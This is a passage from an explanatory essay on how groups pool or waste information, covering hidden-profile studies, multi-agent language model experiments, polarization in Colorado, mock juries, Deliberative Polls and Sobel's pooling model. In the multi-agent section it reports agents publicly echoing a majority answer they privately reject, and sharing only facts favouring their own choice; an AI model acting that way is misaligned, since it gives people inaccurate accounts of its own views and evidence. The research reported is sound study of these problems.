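Sharing estimates brought teammates' answers closer together, and sharing reasons did so even more, but accuracy hardly changed. Teams that exchanged reasons did slightly better on the building, with no discernible difference on the stations. The differences between the three conditions were statistically significant on only three of the ten questions. Hastie and colleagues call the results disappointing and concede that they failed to identify the kinds of questions on which pooling helps.

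Their experiment may have made it hard for pooling to succeed. The instructions encouraged students to keep each new estimate within the range of their team's previous ones. This helps prevent wild guesses, but Dora, Emil and Faye could never have reached 84 by following it. The researchers had also relied on intuition to decide which questions would involve unshared knowledge, so perhaps the teams had less to pool than intended.

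Discussion can also fail to correct an error because everyone shares it. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants revised their estimates after seeing those of their peers. Members of groups whose first estimates were further off on average made larger errors later, even after the researchers controlled for each person's own initial error. They also gave their peers' estimates more weight, which increased the influence of the shared error.

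### Choosing and estimating

Collins distinguishes intellective tasks, which have a solution that people can demonstrate to one another, from judgment tasks, which do not. Hastie and colleagues give an example of an intellective task in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents. Once somebody points out that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, the others can see that the answer is 5 cents.

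On such questions, a minority who know the answer can sometimes persuade the rest of the group. Collins describes a 1938 experiment by Thorndike, who had people answer questions alone and then in groups. When most members of a group had been wrong alone, the group still got the right answer 44 percent of the time. When most had been right, the group got it wrong after discussion 21 percent of the time. Overall, the groups were right 66 percent of the time, slightly more than the 62 percent for a majority vote.

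Nothing comparable happens with an estimate. One of Hastie and colleagues' teams discussed the number of railway stations quite well. The first student multiplied six lines by 25 stops and got 150. The second guessed seven lines with about 15 stops each, or 105. The third named all eight lines, remembered that one added only one stop and another about six, and came to about 130. The second student revised her figure because the third had given more specific information. The true number was 145, so the crudest calculation was closest, but nobody on the team could have known that.

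A choice among several options can be just as hard to check as a numerical estimate, as it was for the student presidents. But when members want different candidates, some of them have to give in, and they may ask for reasons first. With numbers, members can always compromise. If the panelist who knows the important fact says 25 percent and her colleagues say 5, everyone can accept 9. Her colleagues have moved toward her, so both she and they may feel that they have taken her point into account.

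In practice she might get less than a fifth of the weight. Hastie and colleagues found that a weighted average described fairly well how their teams' estimates converged, and that members whose estimates were far from the others' had less influence than members near the middle. Someone with surprising information will usually be far from the others, so she will have little influence when her information matters most.

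Afterwards, the panel rarely finds out what it has lost. A group that picks the wrong suspect in a murder mystery can learn who did it, but a panel that says 9 percent looks right if the event does not happen, and it would have looked right at 25 percent too. Even over twenty separate questions of this kind, the panel would expect about two events at 9 percent and five at 25, a difference that chance can easily obscure. People also tend to be pleased with their group's work. In an experiment by Sniezek and Henry that Collins cites, 98 percent of participants believed that their group's judgments were in the more accurate half of all the groups'.

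Compromise is often the right response, though. When estimates differ because people misread the question or made arithmetic mistakes, averaging cancels some of the error. But from the estimates 5, 5, 5, 5 and 25 alone, a group cannot tell whether the fifth person made a mistake or read a report that nobody else has seen.

### What a panel would have to record

Most panels that publish probabilities do not record enough to show whether this has happened. Recording each member's estimate before the discussion helps, because it shows whether the final figure stayed close to the mean of those estimates. But one would also expect a final figure near the mean if the members all knew the same things and so had nothing to pool.

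To tell these cases apart, the panel would have to know who knew what. Before any discussion, each member could list the facts behind their estimate and say what the estimate would be without each of the important ones. The organizers could then count how many members had listed each fact, and compare its effect on the final figure with its effect on the estimates of those who already knew it. They could check a transcript to see whether the fact came up.

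This still would not allow a regression like Gigone and Hastie's if the panel answered only one question, because it would produce only one final number. Gigone and Hastie could vary who knew which cue and have people judge one student after another. One alternative is to give the complete list of facts to similar experts who took no part in the discussion and ask for their estimates. If they say 25 percent and the panel said 9 percent, the panel probably wasted information.

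The comparison does not require knowing whether the event will ever happen. Lavery and colleagues used a similar standard, measuring accuracy against the best judgment someone could make from all the information a group had, since their dropouts were hypothetical and had no real outcomes. This makes wasted information easier to detect than error on questions whose answers may never be known, although the outside experts could also misjudge the facts.

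Group members may not remember where their beliefs came from, and experts who have followed a subject for years cannot list everything they know. An experimenter can avoid this problem by supplying all the facts, which is easiest when the panelists are computer programs. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) give each language model a private clue and have every model report its probabilities again after each message, which shows how each message changed the group's estimates.

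## Groups of language models on hidden-profile tasks

Researchers now give hidden profiles to groups of language models as well as to people. Each group consists of agents, which are usually copies of one model that receive separate prompts and write messages to one another. Because the researchers write the prompts, they know which agent has which fact. Each agent's facts stay in its prompt during the discussion, so it does not have to work from memory, unlike the students in the 1985 study, who had handed back their sheets.

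In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) turned the 1985 design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for comparing models.

### How HiddenBench works

In each task, several agents choose among options of which one is correct. Agent $i$ starts with the facts

$$I_i = I_s \cup I_i^u$$

where $I_s$ is the shared information and $I_i^u$ the agent's own unshared information. Each agent votes on the basis of $I_i$ alone, exchanges messages with the others for several rounds and votes again. Accuracy is the share of agents that vote for the correct option. Li and colleagues write $Y^{\text{pre}}$ for accuracy before the discussion and $Y^{\text{post}}$ for accuracy after it. $Y^{\text{full}}$ is the accuracy of agents that get every fact at the start and vote without talking. The discussion added $Y^{\text{post}}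 - Y^{\text{pre}}$, and $Y^{\text{full}} - Y^{\text{post}}$ is a rough measure of what the group wasted.

In one task, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready, and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Each of these four facts seems harmless alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, still reachable by its driveway.

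Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks themselves, adapted five from published experiments on people, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They instructed it to write one private fact per agent and shared facts that favor a wrong option even when combined with any single private fact. The right answer was also supposed to become uncertain if any private fact was missing. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 agents attempt each candidate task in ten sessions with all the facts and ten with the facts divided among them. They kept the 57 of 200 candidates on which the agents, voting without discussion, were right at least 80 percent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 percent of the time with only their own.

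GPT-4.1 both wrote and screened these tasks, so passing the screen does not guarantee that other models can solve them. When given all the facts, the 15 models in the main test were between 44 and 98 percent accurate, so the weakest models' failures are partly ordinary reasoning errors.

### Agents and people on the same tasks

Li and colleagues also tested 96 people, recruited online in groups of four, on the three tasks they had written. Participants chatted for up to 15 minutes and earned a dollar for a correct final answer and another if the whole group was right.

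| | Before discussion | After discussion | All the facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The GPT-4.1 agents did better than people when they had all the information and worse when they had to get it from one another. But discussion raised accuracy by similar amounts, 26 points for people and about 22 for the agents. The comparison covers only three tasks, and the agents' prompt limited each message to one or two sentences, which put them at a disadvantage.

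On all 65 tasks, the 15 models, from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, averaged 30.1 percent after discussion, against 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. Before discussion, no model scored above 22 percent. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, gaining 45 points to reach 67 percent, still 31 points below its own score with full information. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing. Most of these groups did better than their members' separate votes, but like the human groups in these experiments, they failed to use facts they had.

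Larger models were not reliably better at hidden-profile tasks, and newer ones still have trouble when they only take turns speaking. Babu and colleagues report that groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents scored 43 percent on HiddenBench after a discussion of this kind and 95 percent when every agent had all the facts.

### What goes unsaid

Li and colleagues tested where the groups fail by making every agent disclose all its facts in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 4 to 93 percent and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17 to 98 percent. Adding an agent that summarized each round raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only to 24 percent, since a summary cannot include a fact that nobody has mentioned.

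Unlike the people who read complete minutes in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment, the agents had little trouble weighing the facts once they had them. This may be partly because a fact in their tasks could rule out an option, as a flooded bridge does, whereas a job candidate's weak point leaves room for argument.

Li and colleagues initially did not tell the GPT-4.1 agents that their facts differed. Telling them raised accuracy on the three hand-written tasks from 23 to 37 percent, and an instruction to share everything raised it to 47 percent. Longer discussions did not reliably improve accuracy, which peaked at 15 rounds and fell to 13 percent at 20.

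Bigger groups did worse. Discussion added 35 points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four and less than one in groups of seven. Some of this decline follows from the design of the tasks. If a group needs every private fact, and each agent mentions its own with probability 0.7, the agents mention all the facts 34 percent of the time in groups of three, 24 percent in groups of four and 8 percent in groups of seven. Committees rarely need every fact to solve a problem, so the decline is probably steeper on these tasks than it would be elsewhere.

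Appointing a dissenter had mixed results, as it does with people. One adversarial agent among four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 49 percent but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89 to 31 percent. Li and colleagues also tried a short procedure on three models, and it helped all of them. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 4 to 80 percent, although nobody had told the agents that their facts differed.

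### Consilience: steering the discussion

Babu and colleagues' system, Consilience, uses the probabilities that agents report after each message to decide what the group should do next. It calculates how uncertain the average of these probabilities is and how much the agents disagree. It also estimates whether the last message repeated old material or added a relevant fact, tracks the length of the discussion, and checks whether confidence exceeds 70 percent early on with little new evidence to support it.

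A controller uses these measures to choose one of four moves: challenge the leading answer, clarify a disagreement, ask for an unshared fact, or bring in an agent that has said little. For a challenge or a clarification, the agent whose probabilities differ most from the average speaks next. For the other two moves, the agent that has spoken least speaks next. The controller can be a set of fixed rules, a small neural network or a language model, and some versions can also end the discussion and call a vote.

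Before making a move, Consilience tries every available move from the same point and scores the state of the discussion after each. If the controller's choice scores too far below the best one, the system replaces it. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the limit on this shortfall using a set of earlier discussions. Under certain assumptions, the method guarantees that the controller's choices stay within the limit at least as often as the designers specify.

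Across 12 models, agents following Consilience's fixed rules averaged 83 percent on HiddenBench, against 26 percent for agents that took turns. They also scored 13 points higher than agents that had all the facts and voted without discussion. Consilience used many more model calls than the voting agents, so the 13-point gain could come from the extra computation as well as from the discussion.

The statistical check seems to have contributed little to accuracy. Without it, the fixed rules averaged 82 percent on the same 12 models. When Babu and colleagues removed one move at a time, accuracy fell most without the move that brings in quiet agents. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the problem is what agents leave out.

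The guarantee applies to the score for the state of the discussion, one round at a time, and not to the answer, so the group can stay within the limit and still be wrong. On a second set of tasks, about planning group travel, the best controller reached 67 percent, against 50 percent for turn-taking, but the smallest model hardly improved. Agents given all the facts and no discussion scored only 37 percent on these tasks, so having every fact in one prompt does not ensure that agents use them well.

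### Facts or conclusions

Discussion among agents uses computation that could instead produce more independent answers. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares groups with separate agents that use the same total amount of text. The table shows how four agents running Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model, did on HiddenBench.

| What the agents exchanged | Accuracy |
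|---|---|
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 69% |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that facts were split | 84% |
| All facts on a common record, with comments | 88% |
| Only their own private facts | 96% |

An agent that had all the facts and the same computing budget as the groups scored 94 percent. The groups that exchanged only facts did about as well, although each member began with only part of the evidence. In the debates, agents drew conclusions from partial facts, and others adopted those conclusions without ever getting the facts. Comments also did some harm, and in one case a misleading argument persuaded an agent that already had all the facts. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found something similar in people who learned their colleagues' preferences early.

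Discussion helps much less when every agent sees the same material. On a test of difficult science questions, He and colleagues found that four Qwen3.8-27B agents did no better after debating than a single agent. They also tested three published collaboration methods, with a smaller model, on six benchmarks where all agents had the same information. None beat a majority vote with the same computing budget.

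All the facts in HiddenBench are true, so its results understate the risk of advising agents to pass on facts. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave groups medical and disaster-response questions and planted plausible falsehoods in both one agent's private information and the shared information. Averaged over seven models and three settings, groups answered 65 percent of the questions correctly but identified the unreliable agent only 14 percent of the time. They often got the right answer because the question did not depend on the false facts, which stayed in the group's record. When Wan and colleagues used such records to draw up broader treatment plans, 43 percent of the plans conflicted with those based on the true facts.

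### Agents with no career to protect

Copies of a language model have no boss to please and no reputation among themselves. If groups of them also fail to use the information their members hold, status and fear do not seem to be necessary for the failure. But the models learned to converse from human text, so they may reproduce the habits of people who did have something to lose. If so, their failures would not be independent evidence about failures in human groups.

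Some evidence supports this reply. The evacuation task casts the agents as community leaders in a study that pays a dollar for a right answer, which could easily lead them to act like human participants. Agents also respond to social pressure in their instructions. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In each round they asked every agent for a public answer and, in a separate query, for one that nobody else would see. Agents gave the majority's answer in public after disagreeing in private more often when the instructions called for team cohesion, and less often when the instructions called for honesty.

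The researchers summarize the process in a simple model. Let $c$ be the chance that an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and $a$ the chance that it then also gives that answer in private. Let $\gamma$ be the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents toward the truth. If only a few agents are right at first, their share changes each round by a factor of

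$$1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma$$

The correct minority's share grows if $c$, the fraction of disagreements that agents hide, is below $\gamma/(\gamma+a)$, and shrinks if $c$ is above it. With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, the threshold is about 0.55. The share then grows by 27 percent a round if agents hide 30 percent of their disagreements, and shrinks by 28 percent a round if they hide 80 percent.

On most of the benchmarks, groups further above their threshold gained less from discussion, as the model predicts. But Mansuri and colleagues found that the model underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority, because it tracks only opinions and leaves out recoveries that happen when someone reveals a decisive fact. They also caution that the private answers are responses to a differently worded query and may not show what a language model "believes".

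Hiding dissent does not seem to be the main problem, though. When agents had to state their private answers openly, the gain from discussion rose for only one of the four models tested, the older GPT-4o-mini. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private. Models that reason at length before answering tended to share the facts that supported their own choice and leave out those that pointed to the right one. This one-sided sharing can happen without fear, and the sampling formula from the student-president experiment does not assume fear either.

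Imitation also cannot easily explain why GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion while Gemini-2.5-Pro gained 45 points, since both learned from human text. Still, models might have picked up one-sided sharing from people, and none of these studies compared them with agents that had learned to communicate without human examples. The safest conclusion is that making it comfortable to speak up may not be enough to get group members to share what they know. The agents' results don't show much about how much fear adds to the problem among people.

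### AI panels that debate a probability

None of these experiments scored the probabilities that agents gave for a future event after debating it. Consilience's agents do report probabilities, but Babu and colleagues use them to steer the discussion, do not assume that they are well calibrated, and score only the final choice. The experiments also did not test whether discussion makes agents' probabilities more extreme, or whether a fact known to more agents gets more weight in a numerical estimate.

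The closest evidence comes from questions with known answers. A panel whose agents all read the same file resembles the groups in He and colleagues' science test, where debate did no better than a single agent's answer. If the agents have searched separate sources, the panel is closer to the groups in HiddenBench, where exchanging facts worked better than exchanging opinions. Either result might not hold for forecasts, where a fact usually just shifts the odds and seldom rules out an option.

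## Group polarization: the Colorado experiment of 2005

In group polarization, discussion moves a group's members further in the direction they already leaned. In 2005 Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie tested this on political opinions by having small groups of like-minded Colorado citizens discuss three disputed policies. Their report, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), takes its title from a proposal for a national day of political discussion.

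### Two cities, ten groups

The researchers chose two cities with opposite politics, Boulder on the left and Colorado Springs on the right. They checked that each recruit fitted the city's reputation, for example by asking about Dick Cheney, then the Republican vice president. They excused people in Boulder who liked him and people in Colorado Springs who did not. The 63 citizens who took part formed ten groups, five from each city and most with six members.

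Each group discussed whether the United States should sign an international treaty to combat global warming, whether employers should give preference to members of traditionally disadvantaged groups, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. Before the discussion, participants privately rated their agreement with each policy from 1 (disagree very strongly) to 10 (agree very strongly). The groups then tried to reach a joint position, and afterwards everyone rated the policies again, privately and anonymously.

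| Policy | Boulder, before and after | Colorado Springs, before and after | Gap between cities, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate treaty | 9.19, 9.44 | 5.13, 2.97 | 4.06, 6.47 |
| Affirmative action | 5.81, 6.38 | 2.84, 1.61 | 2.97, 4.77 |
| Civil unions | 9.22, 9.69 | 2.48, 2.19 | 6.74, 7.50 |

All six averages moved away from 5.5, the middle of the scale, so the cities ended up further apart on every policy. Members of each group also agreed more with one another than before. Because the second ratings were anonymous, participants had little reason to fake this agreement.

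Colorado Springs accounts for about three quarters of the widening, partly because Boulder had little room to move. Boulder's average on the climate treaty was already 9.19 out of 10. The largest shift was in Colorado Springs on the same treaty, where the average had been almost neutral, at 5.13. That average could easily include groups that began slightly in favor. If such a group ended up opposed, it changed its mind rather than polarized, although its shift still widened the gap between the cities.

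### From the risky shift to a "law"

Research on group polarization began with a study that happened to be about risk. In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, asked people to advise imaginary characters who faced a choice between a safe option and a risky, more rewarding one. Participants had to name the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risk. Groups recommended riskier choices than their members had alone, and psychologists called this the risky shift.

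Other dilemmas then produced shifts toward caution. Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) showed that the effect did not depend on risk. French students who talked about President de Gaulle, whom they liked, came to like him more, and those who talked about Americans, whom they disliked, came to dislike them more. The direction of the shift seemed to depend on which way the members already leaned.

Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, brought the finding into legal and political theory. He predicted, for example, that people who tentatively favor gun control would favor it enthusiastically after discussing it together. The evidence is less regular than the word "law" suggests. Hundreds of experiments have found such shifts, but Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, point out that a 1999 experiment by Friedkin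 largely did not find them.

### Why like-minded people move

One explanation of polarization is that members hear new arguments for the side they already favor. Suppose five neighbors are discussing a new bypass, and each judges it by counting arguments for and against. All five know the same argument against the road and the same argument for it, and each also knows two more arguments for it that the others have not heard. Everyone starts with three arguments for and one against. After they have shared everything, each has eleven for and one against, and a moderate supporter has good reason to become a strong one. If all five had known the same two extra arguments, discussion would have left the count at three to one.

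This account, called persuasive arguments theory, requires members to mention things that only they know, which hidden-profile groups often fail to do. That is easier in a polarizing group, though, because the unshared arguments support what everyone in the group already thinks, and Stasser and Titus expected people to volunteer such arguments.

Another explanation is that members compare themselves with the group. People who value boldness, generosity or loyalty to a cause like to think they have at least as much of it as those around them. When they find out the others are just as committed, they take a more extreme view to keep their position relative to the group. This can happen without new arguments, as long as members learn where the others stand.

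Agreement also makes people more confident. Someone who would privately choose 9 on a ten-point scale may say 7 in case she has overlooked something. After five other people agree with her, she may see less reason to hold back. Like the arguments in the bypass example, this can make a whole group more extreme even though no member intended it.

In Colorado these three processes would all have pushed each group in the same direction, so the ratings cannot tell them apart.

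### Betting on football

Gabbay and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which a shift can arise because people decide about one quantity while arguing about another. For instance, members of an investment committee have to agree on a sum of money but spend the meeting discussing how likely the company is to succeed.

Suppose someone believes that an even-odds bet will succeed with probability $p$, and let $\alpha$ measure how much that person dislikes risk. For small sums, a standard approximation gives the best stake as

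$$w = \frac{2p-1}{8\alpha\, p(1-p)}$$

The stake is zero when $p$ is one half and rises faster as $p$ increases, so equal steps in the stake correspond to smaller and smaller steps in $p$.

Suppose three fans would bet $1, $4 and $7 on the same football team. With the risk aversion that best fits Gabbay and colleagues' data in their simplest model, they would put the chance of winning the bet at about 54, 64 and 71 percent. The middle fan's stake is $3 from each of the others, but the fans are arguing about the chance of winning, and on that the middle fan is closer to the boldest one. In the model, these two first agree on $5.50, halfway between their stakes, and the cautious fan then gives in to the majority. This raises the group's stake from an average of $4, although no member was more stubborn or persuasive than the others.

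To test this, the researchers recruited knowledgeable fans of American football and put them in groups of three who had all picked the same team in an upcoming game. Each fan could bet up to $7 of a charity donation. The bets used a point spread, the bookmakers' estimate of the favorite's winning margin. A bet on the favorite succeeds only if the team wins by more than the spread, so each side should have about an even chance. The groups chatted online for at least 20 minutes before making their final bets.

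Of the 160 groups that agreed on a final bet, those backing the favorite raised their average stake by $1.44. Those backing the underdog raised it by 19 cents, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Among the groups that backed the favorite, stakes rose more when members had started further apart ($1.82 against $0.92), and more when all three could talk to one another than when two of them could talk only to the third ($2.10 against $1.07). The model predicts both patterns.

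Gabbay and colleagues think the difference between favorites and underdogs counts against the older theories. Underdog backers presumably also had varied reasons for their choice, so pooling arguments should have raised their bets too. A taste for boldness also doesn't explain why only the favorite's backers became bolder.

Their own explanation is that fans find it easier to discuss who will win the game than whether the margin will beat the spread. If the spread is five points, the three fans backing the favorite would put its chance of winning the game at about 68, 77 and 83 percent, so the middle fan is again nearer the boldest. Three fans who bet the same amounts on the underdog would put the favorite's chance at about 62, 52 and 44 percent. These figures are more evenly spaced, so the middle fan could easily end up nearer the cautious one by chance.

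This test might not rule out the older theories. Strong teams may give fans more to say in their support, which would make the pool of arguments more lopsided for the favorite. The analysis also leaves out the 37 groups that did not agree on a bet. The mechanism depends on a quantity that varies nonlinearly with the probability under discussion, as a stake does, and it is hard to find one in the Colorado experiment, where people rated how much they agreed with a policy.

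The football bets also give a rare hint about whether a shift did harm. If the bookmakers set the spread well, a larger bet put more of the charity's money at risk and earned it nothing on average.

### Juries that raised the damages

An earlier experiment compared groups' decisions with the average of their members' individual judgments, which deliberation should improve on. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) examined punitive damages, the money a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensation for the victim. More than 3,000 citizens eligible for jury service made individual judgments and then deliberated in over 500 mock juries. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median of their members' earlier figures. In 27 percent of cases, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had named beforehand.

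The researchers call this the severity shift and attribute it to "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. Gabbay and colleagues' mechanism instead affects who joins a majority, whereas a rhetorical asymmetry would favor one side even in a conversation between two people.

The jurors also rated how severely the defendant deserved to be punished. Schkade and colleagues found ordinary polarization in these ratings, as discussion raised high ones and lowered low ones. Dollar awards may have shifted differently because they start at zero and have no upper limit. A rating scale has a top and a bottom, so a lenient group can move toward leniency.

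No one knows the correct award in a hypothetical case, so the higher awards may or may not have been errors. But the awards also became less predictable. Feigenson, in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, lists the rise in the size and variability of awards among the main findings of the wider research program. That program, which Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues describe in *Punitive Damages* (2002), covered more than 600 mock juries and the responses of over 8,000 citizens.

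Greater scatter matters even without a correct answer to check against, because it increases expected error unless the typical award also moved closer to the right one. Also, two defendants who behaved identically should not receive very different punishments because they had different juries. However, scatter in dollars grows with the size of the awards. If every jury doubled its median juror's figure, the spread in dollars would double too, even though discussion had added no new disagreement between juries.

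### Deliberative Polls

Not all organized discussion has this effect. In a Deliberative Poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organizers draw a random sample of citizens and assign them at random to small groups. The participants receive balanced briefing materials, discuss policies in their groups with a moderator present, and question experts who disagree with one another. They fill in confidential questionnaires before and after.

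Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, combined 21 of these polls from Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. They looked at each group's average opinion on each issue it discussed, which gave them 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue. With opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, they measured polarization as

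$$P = (\bar{A}_2 - \bar{A}_1)\,S$$

where $\bar{A}_1$ and $\bar{A}_2$ are the group's average opinion before and after the event, and $S$ is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. $P$ is positive when the group moves toward the end of the scale it was already closer to, and negative when it moves the other way.

Polarization occurred in 45.4 percent of the pairs. The mean of $P$ was −0.022, a very small move toward the middle. Luskin and colleagues compare this to the change in a group of 20 people if five lowered their opinion by 0.1 and the rest didn't move, which would be −0.025. Opinions within the groups became more alike in 59.5 percent of cases, but only slightly. The groups did not generally move toward the opinions of their male, richer or better-educated members.

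Opinions in the polls did change, with a group's mean opinion on an issue moving by an average of 0.092 in one direction or the other. The six city averages in Colorado, converted to the same scale, also moved by 0.092. However, the Colorado movements were all outward, while those in the polls mostly canceled out. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since each Colorado figure averages over five groups.

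The slight moderation may be partly a statistical artifact. A randomly formed group of about 15 people will often start close to the middle, and answers to a questionnaire vary a little from one day to the next. If a group's settled opinion is 0.5 but its first questionnaire happens to show 0.54 and its second shows 0.5, the formula records a move toward the middle, although nobody's real opinion changed. Such variation could hide a weak tendency to polarize, but it could hardly hide shifts like the one in Colorado Springs on the climate treaty.

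### America in One Room

The partisan gap between the two Colorado cities widened. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) also studied the gap between parties, in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* In September 2019 they brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room. Over a long weekend, the voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in mixed groups of about 13. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions at about the same times but did not attend.

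The researchers classified 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarized, meaning roughly that most Republicans were on one side, most Democrats on the other, and many in each party held the strongest possible view. After the weekend, the parties' averages were closer together on 22 of the 26. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live legally in the United States fell from 79 to 40 percent. Democratic support for a government bond for every newborn fell from 62 to 21 percent.

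On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans' average support for the Paris climate agreement rose from 3.7 to 4.5, while Democrats' stayed at about 9. In Colorado Springs, by contrast, where conservatives talked only to other conservatives, support for a climate treaty had fallen sharply.

The change was also significant compared with the control group on 20 of the 26 proposals, which makes it hard to attribute to the news or to answering the same questions twice. Fishkin and colleagues add that in earlier polls that tested the parts of the method separately, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that something about the discussion mattered.

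The gap between parties can narrow even when one party becomes more extreme. On whether to reduce the number of refugees, Republicans' average support fell from 7.1 to 4.7, while Democrats, who already opposed the idea, moved further against it, from 3.3 to 2.4. Democrats' opinions polarized, but the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further in the same direction.

### Which conditions matter

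Sunstein had already noted in 1999 that Fishkin's groups did not systematically polarize. He attributed this to the outside materials they received, which supplied arguments on both sides, whereas participants in the classic experiments had only the arguments they brought with them. A balanced briefing gives the bypass neighbors the missing arguments against the road.

The groups also differ in who belongs to them. The Colorado researchers removed people who might have disagreed, while the Deliberative Polls assign people to groups at random, which tends to put some such people in every group. The polls are therefore a weak test of the claim that like-minded people polarize, because a mixed group has no strong shared leaning to exaggerate and its members' arguments are unlikely to be as one-sided. They do count against the broader claim that discussion makes people more extreme in any group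 and setting.

Luskin and colleagues also point to the task. The Colorado groups had to seek a joint position, which rewards members for giving way to an emerging majority. Participants in a Deliberative Poll, by contrast, only have to form their own opinions. Moderators discourage votes and shows of hands, so members hear reasons for and against a policy without learning exactly where everyone stands. That should weaken any urge to keep up with the group.

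These studies don't show how much each condition contributes, because the conditions all change together. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on particular features and call for experiments that vary them one at a time. A forecasting group could easily copy some of the features, such as keeping estimates private until the end. Mixed membership could be harder to arrange, because people who estimate AI risk together have often chosen one another's company.

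### What the Colorado ratings leave open

The Colorado experiment had no control group that rated the policies twice without discussing them, and thinking about a question for longer or answering it a second time might be enough to harden opinions. Chance fluctuation is a less likely explanation, because people picked for strong views would tend to drift back toward the middle on a second rating. The shift also can't be a selection effect, since the same people gave both ratings, although selection did produce much of the initial gap between the cities. The sample is also small, because members of a group influence one another and the 63 participants are therefore closer to ten independent observations.

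The larger gap in the evidence is that the ratings do not show whether opinions became less accurate as they became more extreme. Whether states should allow civil unions is partly a question of values, so the experimenters had no correct answer to check the ratings against.

If each policy has a single right rating that is the same for both cities, at least one city's average must have moved away from it as the gap widened. If the right rating on the climate treaty were 10, for example, Boulder improved and Colorado Springs got worse; if it were 7, both got worse. But we cannot tell from the ratings which city was mistaken, and there may be no single right answer for people who want different things from a policy.

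The experiment therefore cannot show any of the three shortfalls, because each requires a standard for judging which answers are better. A shift past every member's starting point also does not prove that a group reasoned badly, since a jury that pools independent evidence may have good reason to end up more certain than any member was before deliberating.

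## When a shift to the extreme is rational: a jury pooling evidence

In *On the relationship between individual and group decisions*, the economist Sobel (2014) examines how a rational jury's award should relate to the awards its members would have proposed before they talked. He calls a decision moderate if it falls between the lowest and the highest proposal, and he finds that perfectly rational groups will often not be moderate. The mock juries whose awards matched or exceeded their most severe member's figure may therefore have reasoned well.

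### Three jurors at 25 percent

In Sobel's model, the members of a group all want the same thing and differ only in what they know. Each receives a private piece of evidence, called a signal, and recommends the best action given that signal alone. The group then learns every member's signal and takes the best action given all of them.

Suppose a jury must decide whether a manufacturer knew its heaters could catch fire. The jurors agree that the manufacturer knew in about one in ten such lawsuits. Three jurors have each noticed something the others missed. One spotted the date on a memo, another caught a witness contradicting himself, and the third, who once worked in a testing laboratory, saw what a report implied. Each of these observations is three times as likely if the manufacturer knew as if it did not.

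A probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. Each juror's evidence triples the odds to 3 to 9, so each juror alone says 25 percent. When they tell one another what they noticed, the odds triple three times and reach 27 to 9, which is 75 percent. But if all three had noticed only the same memo, the odds would triple once, and the answer should stay at 25 percent however long they talked. If two had noticed the memo and the third had noticed a separate piece of evidence, the answer should be 50 percent.

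The mean of the three estimates is 25 percent in all of these cases, so averaging cannot distinguish them. A vote does no better. If the jurors find against the manufacturer whenever they think it more likely than not that it knew, each would vote for the manufacturer on their own evidence, but all three would vote against it after pooling their evidence.

Sobel's general formula requires the signals to be conditionally independent. Once it is settled whether the manufacturer knew, what one juror noticed must give no further clue to what the others noticed. If member $i$ gives the answer $\theta$ a probability of $q_i(\theta)$ and everyone started from $\pi(\theta)$, the group's probability for $\theta$ should be

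$$\frac{\pi(\theta)\prod_i \left(q_i(\theta)/\pi(\theta)\right)}{\sum_{\omega}\pi(\omega)\prod_i \left(q_i(\omega)/\pi(\omega)\right)}$$

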